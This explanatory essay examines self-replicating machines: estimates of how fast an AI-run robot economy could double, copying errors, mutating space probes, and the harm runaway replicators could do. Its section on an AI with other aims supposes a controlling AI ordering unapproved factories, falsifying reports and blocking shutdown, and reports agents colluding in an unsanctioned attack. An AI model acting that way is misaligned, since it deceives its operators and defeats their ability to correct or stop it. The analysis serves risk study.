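AI has certainly made the thinking faster. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker for designing new proteins by computer, and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for an AI system that predicts how proteins fold. Brevix reports that a new company, Skape Bio, is commercialising small designed proteins that target a large family of cell receptors. These proteins are potential medicines, not construction tools, but designing an enzyme that builds a new material would use many of the same methods.

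AI can suggest candidate materials faster than laboratories can make them. *ATLANT 3D Scales Atomic Level Additive Manufacturing for Chips and AI* describes a machine meant to help laboratories keep up by producing small samples from more than 450 types of material. Researchers then test the samples and use the results to decide what to try next.

AI has also begun to run the experiments. In September 2026, AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* reported on a system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that moves single molecules with a scanning tunnelling microscope. One AI program finds carbon monoxide molecules on a copper surface. Another learns by trial and error how to push them, adjusting the speed and the electrical settings. The system arranged 37 molecules into a honeycomb, and the electrons in it behaved as they do in graphene, a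 sheet of carbon one atom thick. According to Techno-Science's *Esta IA constrói um material, molécula por molécula*, this took about 900 moves over more than 25 hours, and a person still has to repair the microscope's tip when it becomes unstable.

The AI saved the operators much tedious work, but each move still took about a minute. Drexler's rate of a million steps a second is 60 million times faster. More microscopes would help research much more than production. A thousand of them at the Oak Ridge pace could try over a million operations a day, which might be enough to find out fairly quickly how long Smalley's list of reliable reactions is. Together, they would still be 60,000 times slower than one of Drexler's devices.

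## Could ordinary factories run by robots replicate quickly without nanotechnology?

Ordinary factories could probably replicate about once a year without nanotechnology, provided that AI and robots did all the work now done by people in the factories and in the mines and power plants that supply them. The whole industrial economy, including its chip plants, would copy itself, rather than any single robot. Two recent analyses estimate roughly this speed with today's production methods, and ore, fuel and building delays do not change it much. It is less clear whether chip production could keep up, or when full automation will come.

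### An economy that builds its own workers

The world economy makes nearly everything it uses, but it cannot manufacture workers. A country that doubled its factories would need twice as many workers to run them, and a new worker takes about twenty years to grow up. If robots did the work, the factories could also make their own workforce.

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note, Davidson and Hadshar call the resulting growth an "industrial explosion". They expect it to have three stages:

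1. AI directs human workers. It watches them through cameras and microphones, advises them in real time and plans whole factories. More productive workers, better-run firms and an influx of former office workers could together raise physical output about tenfold, but only once.
2. Robots replace the human workers, and robot factories build more robots and more factories.
3. Nanotechnology takes over when ordinary machines cannot build any faster. The stock of machines might then double in days or weeks.

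Robot-run factories are the strongest challenge to the claim that large machines need nanoengineering to replicate. Davidson and Hadshar think individual robots probably won't be able to copy themselves. Instead, a set of factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, until the factories had together produced another set like themselves. The humanoid robot factories of 2026 do only the last part of this work.

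### Two rough estimates

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time in two ways. They start with the value of existing equipment. In 2022, US manufacturers used about $5.4 trillion of buildings and machinery to produce $2.6 trillion of value. (The note prints both figures in billions, which is a slip.) If everything they produced had been new buildings and machinery, the stock would have doubled in

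5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

Better management by AI might cut this by a factor of two to four. But the estimate leaves out labour costs, which are roughly half the cost of making equipment, and complex factories often take more than a year to build. Davidson and Hadshar expect round-the-clock operation to outweigh the labour costs, and their final estimate is a year or less.

The other estimate is based on how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and was twice as productive as the average person could do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But the robots would also need new factories, and building those in weeks instead of a year or two would be extremely expensive. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to between one and two years, then shorten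 it to about a year because AI would also replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's price.

They rightly put less weight on this second method, because a robot that has earned $100,000 can buy another only if somebody else has the factory and parts to make it. Their estimates also differ. The main text gives a doubling time on the order of a year, while the appendix ends with "a few years, rather than months or decades". Neither method accounts for whether the supply chain would deliver steel, motors and electricity in the right proportions.

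### The von Neumann growth rate

Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, does that calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He starts with the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which show what each of 398 industries buys from the others. He adds figures for how much equipment each industry needs and how fast that equipment wears out, then replaces the workers with robots and data centres.

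He is looking for the von Neumann growth rate, named after the same mathematician who worked out the logic of replication. It is the fastest rate at which all industries can grow together if they put everything they make into further growth. An economy with too little steel for its machine shops cannot use them all. The calculation finds the mix of industries in which none limits the growth of the others.

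The idea is easiest to see in an imaginary economy with one product, a general-purpose machine. Suppose that each dollar of yearly output requires k dollars' worth of machines, that a fraction a of the output is used up as materials, and that a fraction d of the machines wears out each year. The growth rate λ is then

λ = (1 − a) / k − d

If k is 0.6, a is 0.5 and d is 0.05, λ is about 0.78 per year. With many industries, x becomes a list of their outputs and the three numbers become tables. A holds the materials that each industry uses, D the replacements for worn-out equipment and B the equipment it needs. Binder solves

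x = Ax + Dx + λBx

for the largest λ that works. The left side is everything the economy makes. The right side divides it into materials, replacements and new equipment, with nothing left over for consumers.

In Binder's central case λ is 0.788 per year, so the doubling time is

T = ln 2 / λ = 0.693 / 0.788 ≈ 0.88 years, or about 10.6 months

This assumes that every plant runs around the clock, as in a wartime emergency, except for maintenance, and that a robot body costs $30,000. At that price, a robot doing work worth $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks, yet the economy takes more than ten months to double, so robots are not the bottleneck. In the fastest-growing mix of output, robots make up only 1.4% and data centres 0.5%, while machinery rises from 1.1% today to 17.1% and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time rises only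 to about a year and a half.

The table converts Binder's growth rates into doubling times. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Emergency operation | No stops at all |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 10 months | 6 months |
| Robots and computing replace labour at a cost | 11 months | 7 months |
| Mining and fuel become more expensive | 12 months | 7 months |
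| New buildings take an average of 6 months to become useful, and equipment 1 month | 14 months | 9 months |
| Consumers receive part of the output | 26 months | 15 months |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the two columns. He also finds similar growth rates for other industrial countries, so the result does not seem to be specific to the United States.

### Building delays, ore and fuel

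Delays matter more in a fast-growing economy than in a slow one. If the economy doubles every ten months, materials that sit in a half-built factory for two years could have doubled more than twice elsewhere. But a two-year delay for all buildings would lengthen Binder's central estimate of the doubling time only to about 17 months, because machinery could still start work at once. Two years is also pessimistic. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, and since builders add materials gradually, the average part of a factory waits only about half the construction time.

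Ore is a smaller problem. Miners would have to dig poorer deposits, which might double or triple the equipment needed for each ton of copper or nickel. But iron is abundant, mining is a small part of the economy, and aluminium can replace copper in many wires. Binder calculates that poorer ores would reduce the growth rate by only about 0.02 per year.

Oil would run short much sooner. He estimates that building enough equipment for an economy four times today's size would largely exhaust it. Coal would last far longer, but burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate. Running everything on nuclear power would give a doubling time of about 17 months, and using solar power with four hours of battery storage would give about 18 or 19 months. The solar figure is too optimistic, because four hours of storage will not last through a night.

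Energy is the tightest bottleneck in Binder's later calculations too. He measures an industry's payback time P, which is how long it takes to produce as much as goes into replacing it, counting indirect inputs. No economy that depends on the industry can grow faster than 1/P, so its doubling time is at least

P × ln 2

With today's solar panels, P for electricity is about 1.6 years, so the doubling time can't be shorter than 13 months, no matter how good the robots are.

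Much of a modern solar panel's mass is there to protect it for 25 years. Binder sketches a thin plastic film that would last one year. With storage and a 1,000-kilometre power line, it would take about ten days to generate the energy used to make it. Allowing for the factories and for delays, the power supply could double in about 16 days. This figure is an energy limit, not a forecast for the whole economy. The film needs a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and Binder thinks that complicated products such as vehicles, robots and chips could multiply more slowly than the power supply.

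### Cheaper machines and older methods

Binder thinks a robot economy could double more than once a year even without new technology. He puts the maximum growth rate between 1 and 2 per year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. Robots need no offices, canteens or driver's cabs, and AI could run the average plant more like the best ones.

Factories could grow faster if their machines were less durable. If the economy doubles every year, it will be a billion times larger by the time a 30-year machine wears out, so for most of its life the machine's output will be a negligible share of the total. It would be better to build a cheaper machine that lasts a few years and spend the savings on growth.

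Old production methods could also return. Since 1947, American industry has replaced workers with machinery, which raises output per worker but means each ton of steel requires more equipment. Binder calculates that the maximum rate at which industry could grow if labour were free has more than halved over this period. Once robots make labour cheap, an old steel mill with many workers and little machinery may replicate faster than a modern one with few workers. More advanced manufacturing may therefore not always mean faster replication.

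These improvements are harder to verify than the one-year estimate. Binder is most confident about removing offices and other things that exist for human workers. The savings from flimsier machines depend partly on rough engineering guesses, many made by an AI model.

Forethought expects further gains from experience. In many industries costs fall by half after production has doubled a few times, and if robots become half as expensive, they can multiply twice as fast. Suppose that this happens after every three doublings, starting from a doubling time of 12 months. All the doublings would then fit into

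3 × (12 + 6 + 3 + …) = 72 months

The experience curve has to flatten somewhere, because an infinite number of doublings in six years is impossible. The curve gives us a reason to expect acceleration, but we can't use it to predict how far that acceleration would go.

### Could chips hold everything back?

Some readers of Binder's series objected that doubling the production of advanced chips every year would be very difficult with current technology. Chipmaking is complicated and its equipment has long lead times. Chip production might limit growth after the fourth doubling even if it did not limit the first.

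Binder, replying as djbinder, wrote that chips are too small a part of the equipment an economy needs to be the bottleneck, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost. He added that an economy could make up for long lead times by building a larger chip industry. He acknowledged that he had not studied the question in detail, and that one of the larger sectors in his tables might hide the bottleneck.

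This is a serious gap, because the tables count in dollars and don't distinguish lathes from the equipment that prints patterns on chips. A small share of spending is reassuring only if more spending produces more chips. If the chip industry could grow by no more than 20% a year, factories that each need a fixed number of new chips could grow no faster in the long run. Like a vitamin part, chips would limit the factories to doubling about once every four years, even if chips made up only 0.1% of spending.

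The number of chips required is also uncertain. Binder uses an estimate that matching a human brain takes 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, which would let one server replace more than a hundred workers. The plausible range for that estimate spans four orders of magnitude, but his pessimistic case allows for only a tenfold increase in the computing required. He acknowledges that a thousandfold increase could slow growth considerably, though he expects the slowdown to be temporary because computing costs are falling.

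Designers could save advanced chips for the work that needs them and use older ones to control furnaces and conveyors. More efficient AI would also help. The need for chips therefore seems more likely to lengthen the doubling time than to stop replication, since people already know how to build chip plants. But the ten-month figure should carry a wider margin of error than Binder's tables suggest.

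### Starting from today's economy

The von Neumann rate describes an economy that already has the right mix of industries, but today's US economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. The second part of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates the fastest way to shift to the right mix while keeping people's consumption at its current level.

Machinery and metal production could double within months because they start so small. Energy, the slowest of the important sectors, would take 2.4 years to double if every plant ran around the clock and there were no construction delays. With half-year delays and half of all output going into investment, the first doubling would take 4.3 years and the second 2.3. By about the fourth year, there would be more than 20 million robots.

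The investment could start small. Suppose that investors divert a share s of the existing economy's yearly output Y into a fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes. After t years that sector has equipment worth

K = (s × Y / λ) × (e<sup>λt</sup> − 1)

In the long run, cutting the share of output devoted to a replicating industry to a tenth has the same effect as starting a few years later. In Binder's example, devoting 13% of output doubles the economy's total production in about five years, and devoting 0.1% doubles it in about twelve. A replicating industry could therefore start without a whole country's support, but it would still need suppliers for everything it could not yet make.

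### Will anyone automate and reinvest that much?

People may prefer to consume what the factories make rather than reinvest it. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, a summary for general readers, Binder (2026) calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would still double every 20 months. He expects competition to keep investment high. If two equal countries could both grow at 0.8 per year but one consumed half its output, the other would be producing about twice as much after two years. Binder thinks that regulation would slow growth but that growth would be very hard to stop completely, because any country that allowed the robots would become much richer within a few years.

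Full automation is a much larger assumption. In 2024 there were about 4.7 million industrial robots in the world, or 177 for every 10,000 factory workers, according to International Federation of Robotics figures in La Nación's *La fábrica del futuro*. Companies installed 542,000 that year, and yearly installations had levelled off since the pandemic. Forethought notes that the last doubling of the world's robots took six years. In the 1980s General Motors planned a factory in Michigan that would run without people, but its robots could not tell car models apart or fit a bumper, and the company closed it.

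Binder has a reasonable answer to the General Motors example. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they could not see or think. People have used remote-controlled manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later to build underwater and perform surgery. So the hardware can do skilled work under a competent operator, and AI increasingly provides that control. He argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also learn to operate robots.

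Some tasks might still need people. Binder calculates that if people had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold, or a little more than four doublings, before it ran short of workers. This assumes that everyone freed from the other nineteen tasks would be willing and able to move to the remaining one. Once workers ran short, human labour would be the vitamin part, and growth would slow sharply unless someone automated the last tasks.

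Economists who expect slower growth mostly question the timing. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, are very optimistic about AI but call growth above 10% a year "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5% as a baseline. They forecast gross domestic product, the market value of what an economy produces, whereas Binder counts physical output. If robots made goods much cheaper, physical output could rise far more than its market value.

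The two forecasts still conflict if full automation comes soon. A doubling of energy output in 4.3 years is growth of about 17% a year, and it would be strange if that barely affected the rest of the economy. If automation takes until the late 2030s, both forecasts could be right, because Binder's calculation starts when automation is complete and doesn't predict when that will happen. Vasco Grilo made a similar point when he reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commenting that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little information about how likely it is.

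### Why large replicators could pay after all

Freitas and Merkle argued in 2004 that only microscopic replicators make commercial sense, because a large one takes between a month and a year to copy itself. Binder's and Forethought's estimates are close to the top of that range. The main difference is that Freitas and Merkle assumed the owner would have to pay skilled people to operate the machines remotely.

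Suppose each factory needs 100 operators. A thousand factories would need 100,000, which a large company could perhaps hire. The millionfold increase that Freitas and Merkle used as their example would need about 105 million, more than half the workforce of the United States. Wages would rise long before then, and at some point there would be nobody left to hire. Factories that need human operators therefore couldn't keep multiplying exponentially, because their number could grow only as fast as people could be recruited.

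Robots remove that limit because the factories can make them. In Binder's tables, paying for robots and computing lowers the growth rate only from 0.85 to 0.79 per year. The economic argument against large replicators, which was sound for machines run by people, does not apply to machines run by AI.

It would regain some force if much faster nanofactories were already on sale, so the answer depends on which technology arrives first.

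### Which would come first?

Every process in Binder's tables already works in ordinary factories, and only the ability to run them without people is missing. A nanofactory needs a long series of inventions, beginning with reactions that no laboratory has yet performed. Forethought therefore puts nanotechnology last, after robot factories have been multiplying for some time. On this view, large machines would first replicate by conventional means and later switch to nanoscale methods to go faster.

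Nanofactories could come first if AI solves the scientific problems quickly, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. Forethought also allows for this, but points out that some technologies may have to wait for more laboratories and equipment. That seems a weak reason to expect a long delay here, since today's industry could build a thousand scanning probe microscopes without an industrial explosion. If the first doubling of the energy supply takes about four years, a nanofactory would need to arrive within a few years of full automation to overtake ordinary factories before they had grown much. That would be very fast for a technology that has so far built carbon chains of at most four atoms, though AI has recently sped up research in other fields more than most people expected.

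Small tools also have a speed advantage above the nanoscale, so there are intermediate steps between ordinary factories and nanotechnology. If every machine sped up in proportion as it shrank, a factory that doubles in a year would double in about ten weeks at one-fifth scale. The real gain would be smaller because furnaces and electric motors do not scale down as well. But designers could pursue speed with centimetre- and millimetre-sized machines for a long time before they needed to place atoms.

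It is also uncertain how much faster nanotechnology would eventually be. Forethought bases its estimate of days or weeks on fruit flies, whose populations can double in days, and rats, whose populations take about six weeks. Both animals grow using molecular machinery, so their growth rates provide little evidence about the limits of ordinary factories. They don't establish how fast nanofactories could replicate either, because nanofactories would still need energy.

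A hundred tons of Drexler's nanofactories, at 1.1 kilowatts per kilogram, would give off about 110 megawatts of heat, and that energy has to come from their power supply or raw material. If the machines copied themselves every hour, ten more doublings would in theory take less than half a day and raise the heat output to more than 110 gigawatts, as much as a hundred large power stations produce. The power stations, or the chemical plants supplying the raw material, could not also double every hour.

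Binder thinks that even advanced nanotechnology would need weeks to double if it had to store electricity and send it over long distances. If it captured sunlight where it worked, he cannot rule out a doubling time of several days. A small nanofactory using outside supplies could still copy itself in an hour. At the scale of an economy, nanotechnology's speed advantage over well-designed ordinary factories might shrink from a factor of thousands to a factor of ten or less.

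## How could a replicating group depart from its intended limits?

A replicating group could exceed its limits through copying errors, badly written rules, a lost command link, deliberate misuse, or a controlling AI with aims of its own. Copying errors are mainly a danger with small, fast replicators, which produce far more copies and generations. For robots and factories that take months to copy themselves, misuse and a misdirected AI matter more, because either could redirect a whole group at once even if every machine worked as designed.

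### Copying errors

A replicator that carries its own description has to copy it for its offspring, and each bit has a small chance, u, of changing in the process. If the description has N bits and the errors are independent, the share of perfect copies is

(1 − u)<sup>N</sup> ≈ e<sup>−uN</sup>

If a description has 10<sup>9</sup> bits (125 megabytes) and the error rate is 10<sup>−12</sup> per bit, uN is 0.001, so about one copy in a thousand contains a new error.

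Ellery and Eiben use the same formula in *To evolve or not to evolve* and give error rates from spacecraft engineering. The table applies those rates to a description of 10<sup>9</sup> bits.

| Error rate per bit | Source of the rate | Perfect copies | Copies with a new error, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>−6</sup> | Typical for spacecraft communications | Practically none | Practically all |
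| 10<sup>−9</sup> | Routinely achievable in space systems | 37% | 632,000 |
| 10<sup>−12</sup> | Example above | 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 10<sup>−15</sup> | Ellery and Eiben's desired rate | 99.9999% | 1 |

Longer descriptions are more likely to be copied with errors. NASA's engineers estimated that the description of their lunar factory would take 272 billion bits. At that length, an error rate of 10<sup>−12</sup> per bit would leave only 76% of copies perfect.

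A robot can pass on a fault even when its blueprint is unchanged. Freitas and Merkle quote the nanotechnology researcher Chris Phoenix on "physical mutation", in which a badly made robot arm builds other arms with the same fault.

Most errors break the machine. If one gear comes out a little too wide, it no longer meshes with its neighbour. A second error that widens the neighbour to match is very unlikely. Living things tolerate small changes much better, because they evolved through them. Engineers go directly to a design that works, and there may be no other working design similar enough for a random error to produce. Drexler concludes, in a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, that building a self-replicating machine does not entail building one that can evolve. Experiments with self-copying computer programs support his conclusion. Ellery and Eiben cite a case in which a program can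 copy itself but every possible mutation stops its offspring from copying themselves.

This protection depends on how the designers write the description. A Foresight Institute comment on Drexler's argument points out that evolution acts on the genome, so a machine's capacity to evolve depends on whether a small change to one working description can produce another. Von Neumann preferred a recipe of building steps to a blueprint of parts. Changing one step in a recipe can alter many parts together, perhaps so that they still fit, so Freitas and Merkle suggest blueprints for machines that should not evolve.

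### Selection, and why size matters

For a population of machines to evolve, its members must multiply and pass on their traits, sometimes with errors. Some of the inherited differences must also affect how well the machines survive or copy themselves. Errors that help copying then become more common, whatever the designers wanted the machines to do.

Suppose one machine in a thousand inherits a change that lets it copy itself in 90% of the usual time. If nothing runs short, the faster machines equal the rest in number after about 90 normal doubling times. That is 90 years for a factory that doubles once a year, but only 25 hours for a nanoscale replicator that doubles every 1,000 seconds. Neither population could really double 90 times, but the faster machines would still spread much sooner among the nanoscale replicators.

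Freitas and Merkle think that small replicators evolve more readily than large ones. They estimate that microscale machines might produce offspring up to a million times faster and so test many more random changes. There would also be more of them. A hundred tons of replicators could be one lunar factory or 10<sup>20</sup> nanobots, each with the mass of a bacterium. Even if each nanobot's description had only a million bits, about 10<sup>14</sup> of them would contain a new error at a rate of 10<sup>−12</sup> per bit.

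A machine can escape a limit without evolving, however, if an error disables whatever stops it from copying. In *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, Ellery (2022) designs a counter for lunar replicators based on the caps at the ends of chromosomes, which shorten each time a cell divides. Each round of copying removes one memory cell from a tail, and copying ends when the tail is gone. If every machine makes two offspring per round, 13 rounds give 3<sup>13</sup>, or about 1.6 million machines. But a second counter has to hold each machine to two offspring, and if that counter fails, the machine could go on copying without limit, which Ellery compares to cancer.

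An accident is much more likely to break a counter than to improve a factory. If each machine had a one-in-a-million chance of a fault that breaks its counter, the chance of at least one such fault would be about 80% among 1.6 million machines and 0.1% among a thousand. Here too, large machines are safer mainly because there are fewer of them.

### Models of mutating space probes

Nobody has a self-replicating machine to study, but several researchers have modelled mutation in self-replicating space probes. They want to explain why we see no alien probes, even though a single civilisation could have filled the galaxy with them. One suggestion is that some probes mutate into predators that take other probes apart for materials. This is plausible as engineering, because a finished machine is a much better source of parts than rock.

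In *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, Forgan (2019) simulated predator and prey probes spreading among 500 stars. The predators multiply only by eating other probes, so their numbers fall when prey becomes scarce. The two populations either stabilise or rise and fall in cycles, and many unmutated probes survive. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) gives another reason for their survival. Predators that appear later can't overtake all the original probes, because the originals have a head start and spread outwards in every direction. A group confined to one planet couldn't outrun predators this way.

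Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, object that a mutated probe would probably still be able to use ordinary raw materials. With x original probes and y mutated ones, their model is

dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx

The originals multiply at rate α, turn into mutants at rate B, and are eaten by mutants at a rate set by β. The mutants gain from eating originals (δ), multiply by using raw materials (A), and wear out (γ). If A is larger than γ, the mutants can grow without prey. Once the number of mutants, y, exceeds (α − B)/β, the originals decline, and they eventually die out because the mutants keep multiplying. The mutants then grow exponentially at about the pace the originals would have kept. The result is the same if the mutation happened only once, so that B is zero.

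Predation does not reliably wipe out the machines in either model. But both models assume a working mutant that can dismantle its relatives, which Drexler argues is unlikely to arise.

Accumulated wear in the manufacturing process might stop a group instead. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, describes probes whose machine tools become slightly less accurate with each generation, without a single bit of the description changing. In what he calls a toy model, every copy loses 5% of its parent's function, so the function left after n generations is

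S = 0.95<sup>n</sup>

Copying slows as S falls and stops when S drops below 0.1, after 45 generations. Living cells avoid this decline because they make their parts accurately enough for the errors to level off. Kowald thinks engineers could do the same but would have little reason to, since a less accurate probe is smaller and quicker to build.

On Earth, such a decline would come too late to help. In Kowald's model, the twentieth copy takes about three times as long as the first, but a group that doubled with each generation would have a million members by then.

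### Limits on each machine but not on the group

In Philip K. Dick's 1955 story "Autofac", which Freitas and Merkle quote, the machines exceed their intended limits without breaking their rules. A network of automated factories keeps consuming raw materials after a five-year war has ended. Each factory stays within its own area, but one character explains that "the network itself is unbounded". The network has already used up half a dozen basic minerals.

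A rule that limits how many copies each factory may build can still let the group grow without end. Suppose each factory may build only two copies of itself. The first factory builds two, those two build four, and the twentieth generation of copies contains about a million factories, all of which have obeyed the rule. If each factory could build only one copy, the group would grow much more slowly, by one factory per generation, but it would still keep growing. To stop growth, the rule has to cap the total number of factories or the number of generations.

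A replicating group could exceed its intended limits, whatever the size of its machines, if the rules apply to single machines or sites and nobody with the power to intervene tracks the total. This seems more likely with large machines. A robot-run economy would consist of thousands of plants with different owners, and each plant could stay within its permit while the whole economy doubled every year.

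A rule can also target the wrong machines. Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* compares two hypothetical nanofactories. One builds products from simple chemicals such as acetylene, while the other only snaps together ready-made blocks, which is perhaps a tenth of the work. The second could probably copy itself, because it could itself be made of such blocks. The first could not copy itself, although it could make everything the second can, as well as the second nanofactory. A ban on self-replicating machines would therefore allow the more capable nanofactory and forbid the simpler one. With large robots, the same ban might cover the magnetic cubes built at Cornell in 2005 but miss an industrial network in which no single robot or factory copies itself.

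### When nobody can give the order to stop

The people in "Autofac" cannot correct the factories because they have no way to tell them that the war is over. A lost link makes a group depart from its limits only if the machines keep working by default. In a broadcast architecture, replication stops if the transmitter goes silent, because no machine holds complete instructions. A group that has a description of itself, power and materials can keep following its last orders even if they no longer make sense.

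Large replicators can more easily operate without a link to outside instructions because they have more room to store their own. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a non-profit group whose analysis Freitas and Merkle quote, notes that a full set of blueprints and the computers to interpret them would take up significant space in a nanobot. A self-replicating factory could store its whole description on a memory card. It would still stop eventually if it needed imported chips and losing the link also ended deliveries.

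The link may also work while nobody has the authority to use it. The company that owns the factories might go bankrupt, or two governments might claim them after a war and send contradictory orders. Encrypting the commands would keep hijackers out, but if the rightful operators lost the keys, it would also block anyone trying to stop the factories remotely.

### Misuse and hijacking

The futurist Ray Kurzweil (2006) does not think accidents are the main danger. He argues that a machine that is deadly on a massive scale takes "very exquisite engineering", just as an atomic bomb does, so nobody is likely to build one by mistake, though somebody might build one on purpose. He also warns that determined people could defeat a broadcast architecture.

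The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology goes further and says that molecular manufacturing poses no risk at all of accidental "grey goo", the popular name for nanobots that consume the environment. Such a nanobot would have to combine five abilities in one tiny package:

- moving through the environment
- keeping out harmful chemicals and ultraviolet light
- storing and interpreting its own blueprints
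- breaking down random chemicals into usable ones
- building nanoscale machinery from them

A nanofactory would have only some of these abilities, and its tools would stop working if someone removed them from the factory. The Center worries instead about blackmailers, and about hobbyists who might release replicators for the same reasons people release computer viruses.

This is a good argument about nanobots, but it applies less well to large robots. A robot-run economy would have mines and refineries to produce materials, trucks to move them, factories to build machines and computers to store the designs. Companies would develop and connect all of these for ordinary commercial reasons. No one would need a destructive aim to assemble a complete replicator, so an accidental departure is less far-fetched than it is for nanobots.

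The motive for misuse is also stronger. The Center sees essentially no military value in grey goo, whereas an army that controlled a replicating industrial network could use it to make weapons. In a 2004 paper quoted by Freitas and Merkle, Drexler expected weapons to be a greater concern than runaway nanomachines because weapons would be easier to build and more likely to attract investment.

A hijacker may not want the machine that replicates. In the Foresight Institute's example, a government trying to catch up in nanotechnology would gain more from seizing the acetylene machine than from seizing the block-snapper. Similarly, a plant that makes machine tools might be more useful to a hijacker than a robot that can assemble a copy of itself from modules.

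A hobbyist could hardly build and hide a 100-ton factory, so the more likely culprits are governments, companies and criminals with access to someone else's factories. They would not have to move any machinery if they could take over the computers that control it.

### An AI with other aims

In 2004, Freitas and Merkle did not expect early replicators to contain advanced AI. They estimated that a simple medical nanobot needs about 1,000 computer operations a second and a sophisticated one up to a billion, compared with at least 10<sup>13</sup> for human-level intelligence. They thought basic replicators would probably come long before human-level AI, and that adding such an AI to a replicator would make it more dangerous.

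For large machines, the order has reversed, since AI can already do much skilled work but no machine can yet copy itself from raw materials. A nanobot might not need AI, but the yearly doubling that Binder and Forethought estimate for ordinary factories depends on it.

If the AI in charge pursued aims that its operators did not share, the robots could copy themselves perfectly and still depart from their limits. For example, the AI might order more factories than anyone had approved and report false figures. Error correction would not help, because the robots' descriptions would contain no errors. To keep the group growing, the AI would need control of the supply chain, or people willing to provide whatever was missing. It would also have to prevent its operators from correcting it or shutting it down in time.

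An AI could also deliberately redesign the next generation of machines. Freitas and Merkle's reassurance about large replicators applies only to those that vary through random mutation. A factory run by an AI engineer could change substantially in a single generation.

There is already some evidence of AI systems acting together against their operators' rules. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another coordinated an unsanctioned attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, according to an investigation by the evaluator METR and Redwood Research, summarised in Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR had already predicted in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that rogue deployments, in which AI runs without its developer's permission, could soon become substantially more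 robust.

The agents in the July attack were software running on computers that people had built, and they made no machines. No AI yet controls enough industry to replicate that industry. But departing from limits in this way requires both disobedience and physical control, and the attack is direct evidence that agents can disobey, even when their developer has tried to keep them apart.

### Which causes matter most for large robots

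Deliberate misuse and a misdirected AI are the most serious reasons large robots might depart from their limits, because either could affect every machine on the same day. A mutation starts in one machine, so people might notice it while the others are still working properly. It is hard to say whether misuse or misdirected AI is worse. People have always misused powerful machines, so misuse requires no new assumptions, while the evidence about AI is recent and comes from software. But as AI takes over more of the work of running factories, even a human hijacker will probably have to act through it.

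Badly specified limits may well be the most common cause, since they can occur without malice or a fault. They would usually be easier to correct, if someone still had the authority to change them and a working link to the robots. Losing that link is most dangerous when combined with another cause, because it could make a correctable mistake permanent.

Copying errors rank last among the possible causes. A factory that doubled every year would become 1,024 factories in ten years. If each factory's description were 10<sup>9</sup> bits long and copied with an error rate of 10<sup>−12</sup> per bit, the 1,023 new factories would contain about one new error in total, which would most likely break the factory that inherited it. This ranking might not hold for every robot larger than a nanobot. The Cornell cubes copied themselves in two and a half minutes. If robots that size could make their own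 parts at close to that speed, they could produce more generations in a day than the factories would in a century.

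## What harm could a runaway group do, and how does its size change the danger?

A runaway group of replicators could consume living things, take over land and energy, overheat the planet, price people out of what they need to live, or attack people directly. Nanobots would threaten living matter most, and people might have only hours or days to respond. Robots and factories that double in number once a year would leave more time, but they would be harder to remove because they could hold territory, make weapons and run much of the economy that people depend on. Large robots built by nanofactories could both multiply quickly and be hard to remove.

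### Nanobots that feed on living matter

The first detailed calculation of how fast nanobots could consume the biosphere comes from Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. Nanobots would target living matter because it contains both the carbon they are made of and the energy they need. Ordinary rock has little of either. Freitas puts the mass of all life at 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> kilograms, 23% of it carbon, so the nanobots could reach a total mass M of about 1.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> kilograms. If the first nanobot has mass M<sub>0</sub> and copies itself in a time τ, reaching M takes

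t = τ × ln(M / M<sub>0</sub>)

The smallest plausible nanobot of this kind has about 70 million atoms, weighs 1.7 × 10<sup>−18</sup> kilograms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. The logarithm is then about 76, and t is 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours.

Nanobots would also need time to spread. Drifting on a wind of 10 metres a second, they would take nearly a month to spread around the world from one place. Releasing them at 10,000 sites could cut that to six hours. Scarce elements could slow them further. The nanomachine parts that engineers have designed on paper contain so much sulphur that collecting it might make copying up to 41 times slower.

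A nanobot able to digest every kind of living thing would be very hard to design. Freitas thinks the greatest near-term risk may come from simpler ones that eat a single uniform, energy-rich material, such as tyre rubber or the tar in asphalt. The world's roads contain about 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> kilograms of asphalt, and vehicles would carry the nanobots from one stretch to the next.

### How much warning the heat would give

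Heat is a tighter limit on ecophagy than travel. Freitas assumes that making a kilogram of nanobots releases 100 megajoules, so if too many work at once, they will boil or burn their own food. At a surface temperature T, the extra heat that Earth can radiate into space is

P = 4πR<sup>2</sup>εσT<sup>4</sup> − S

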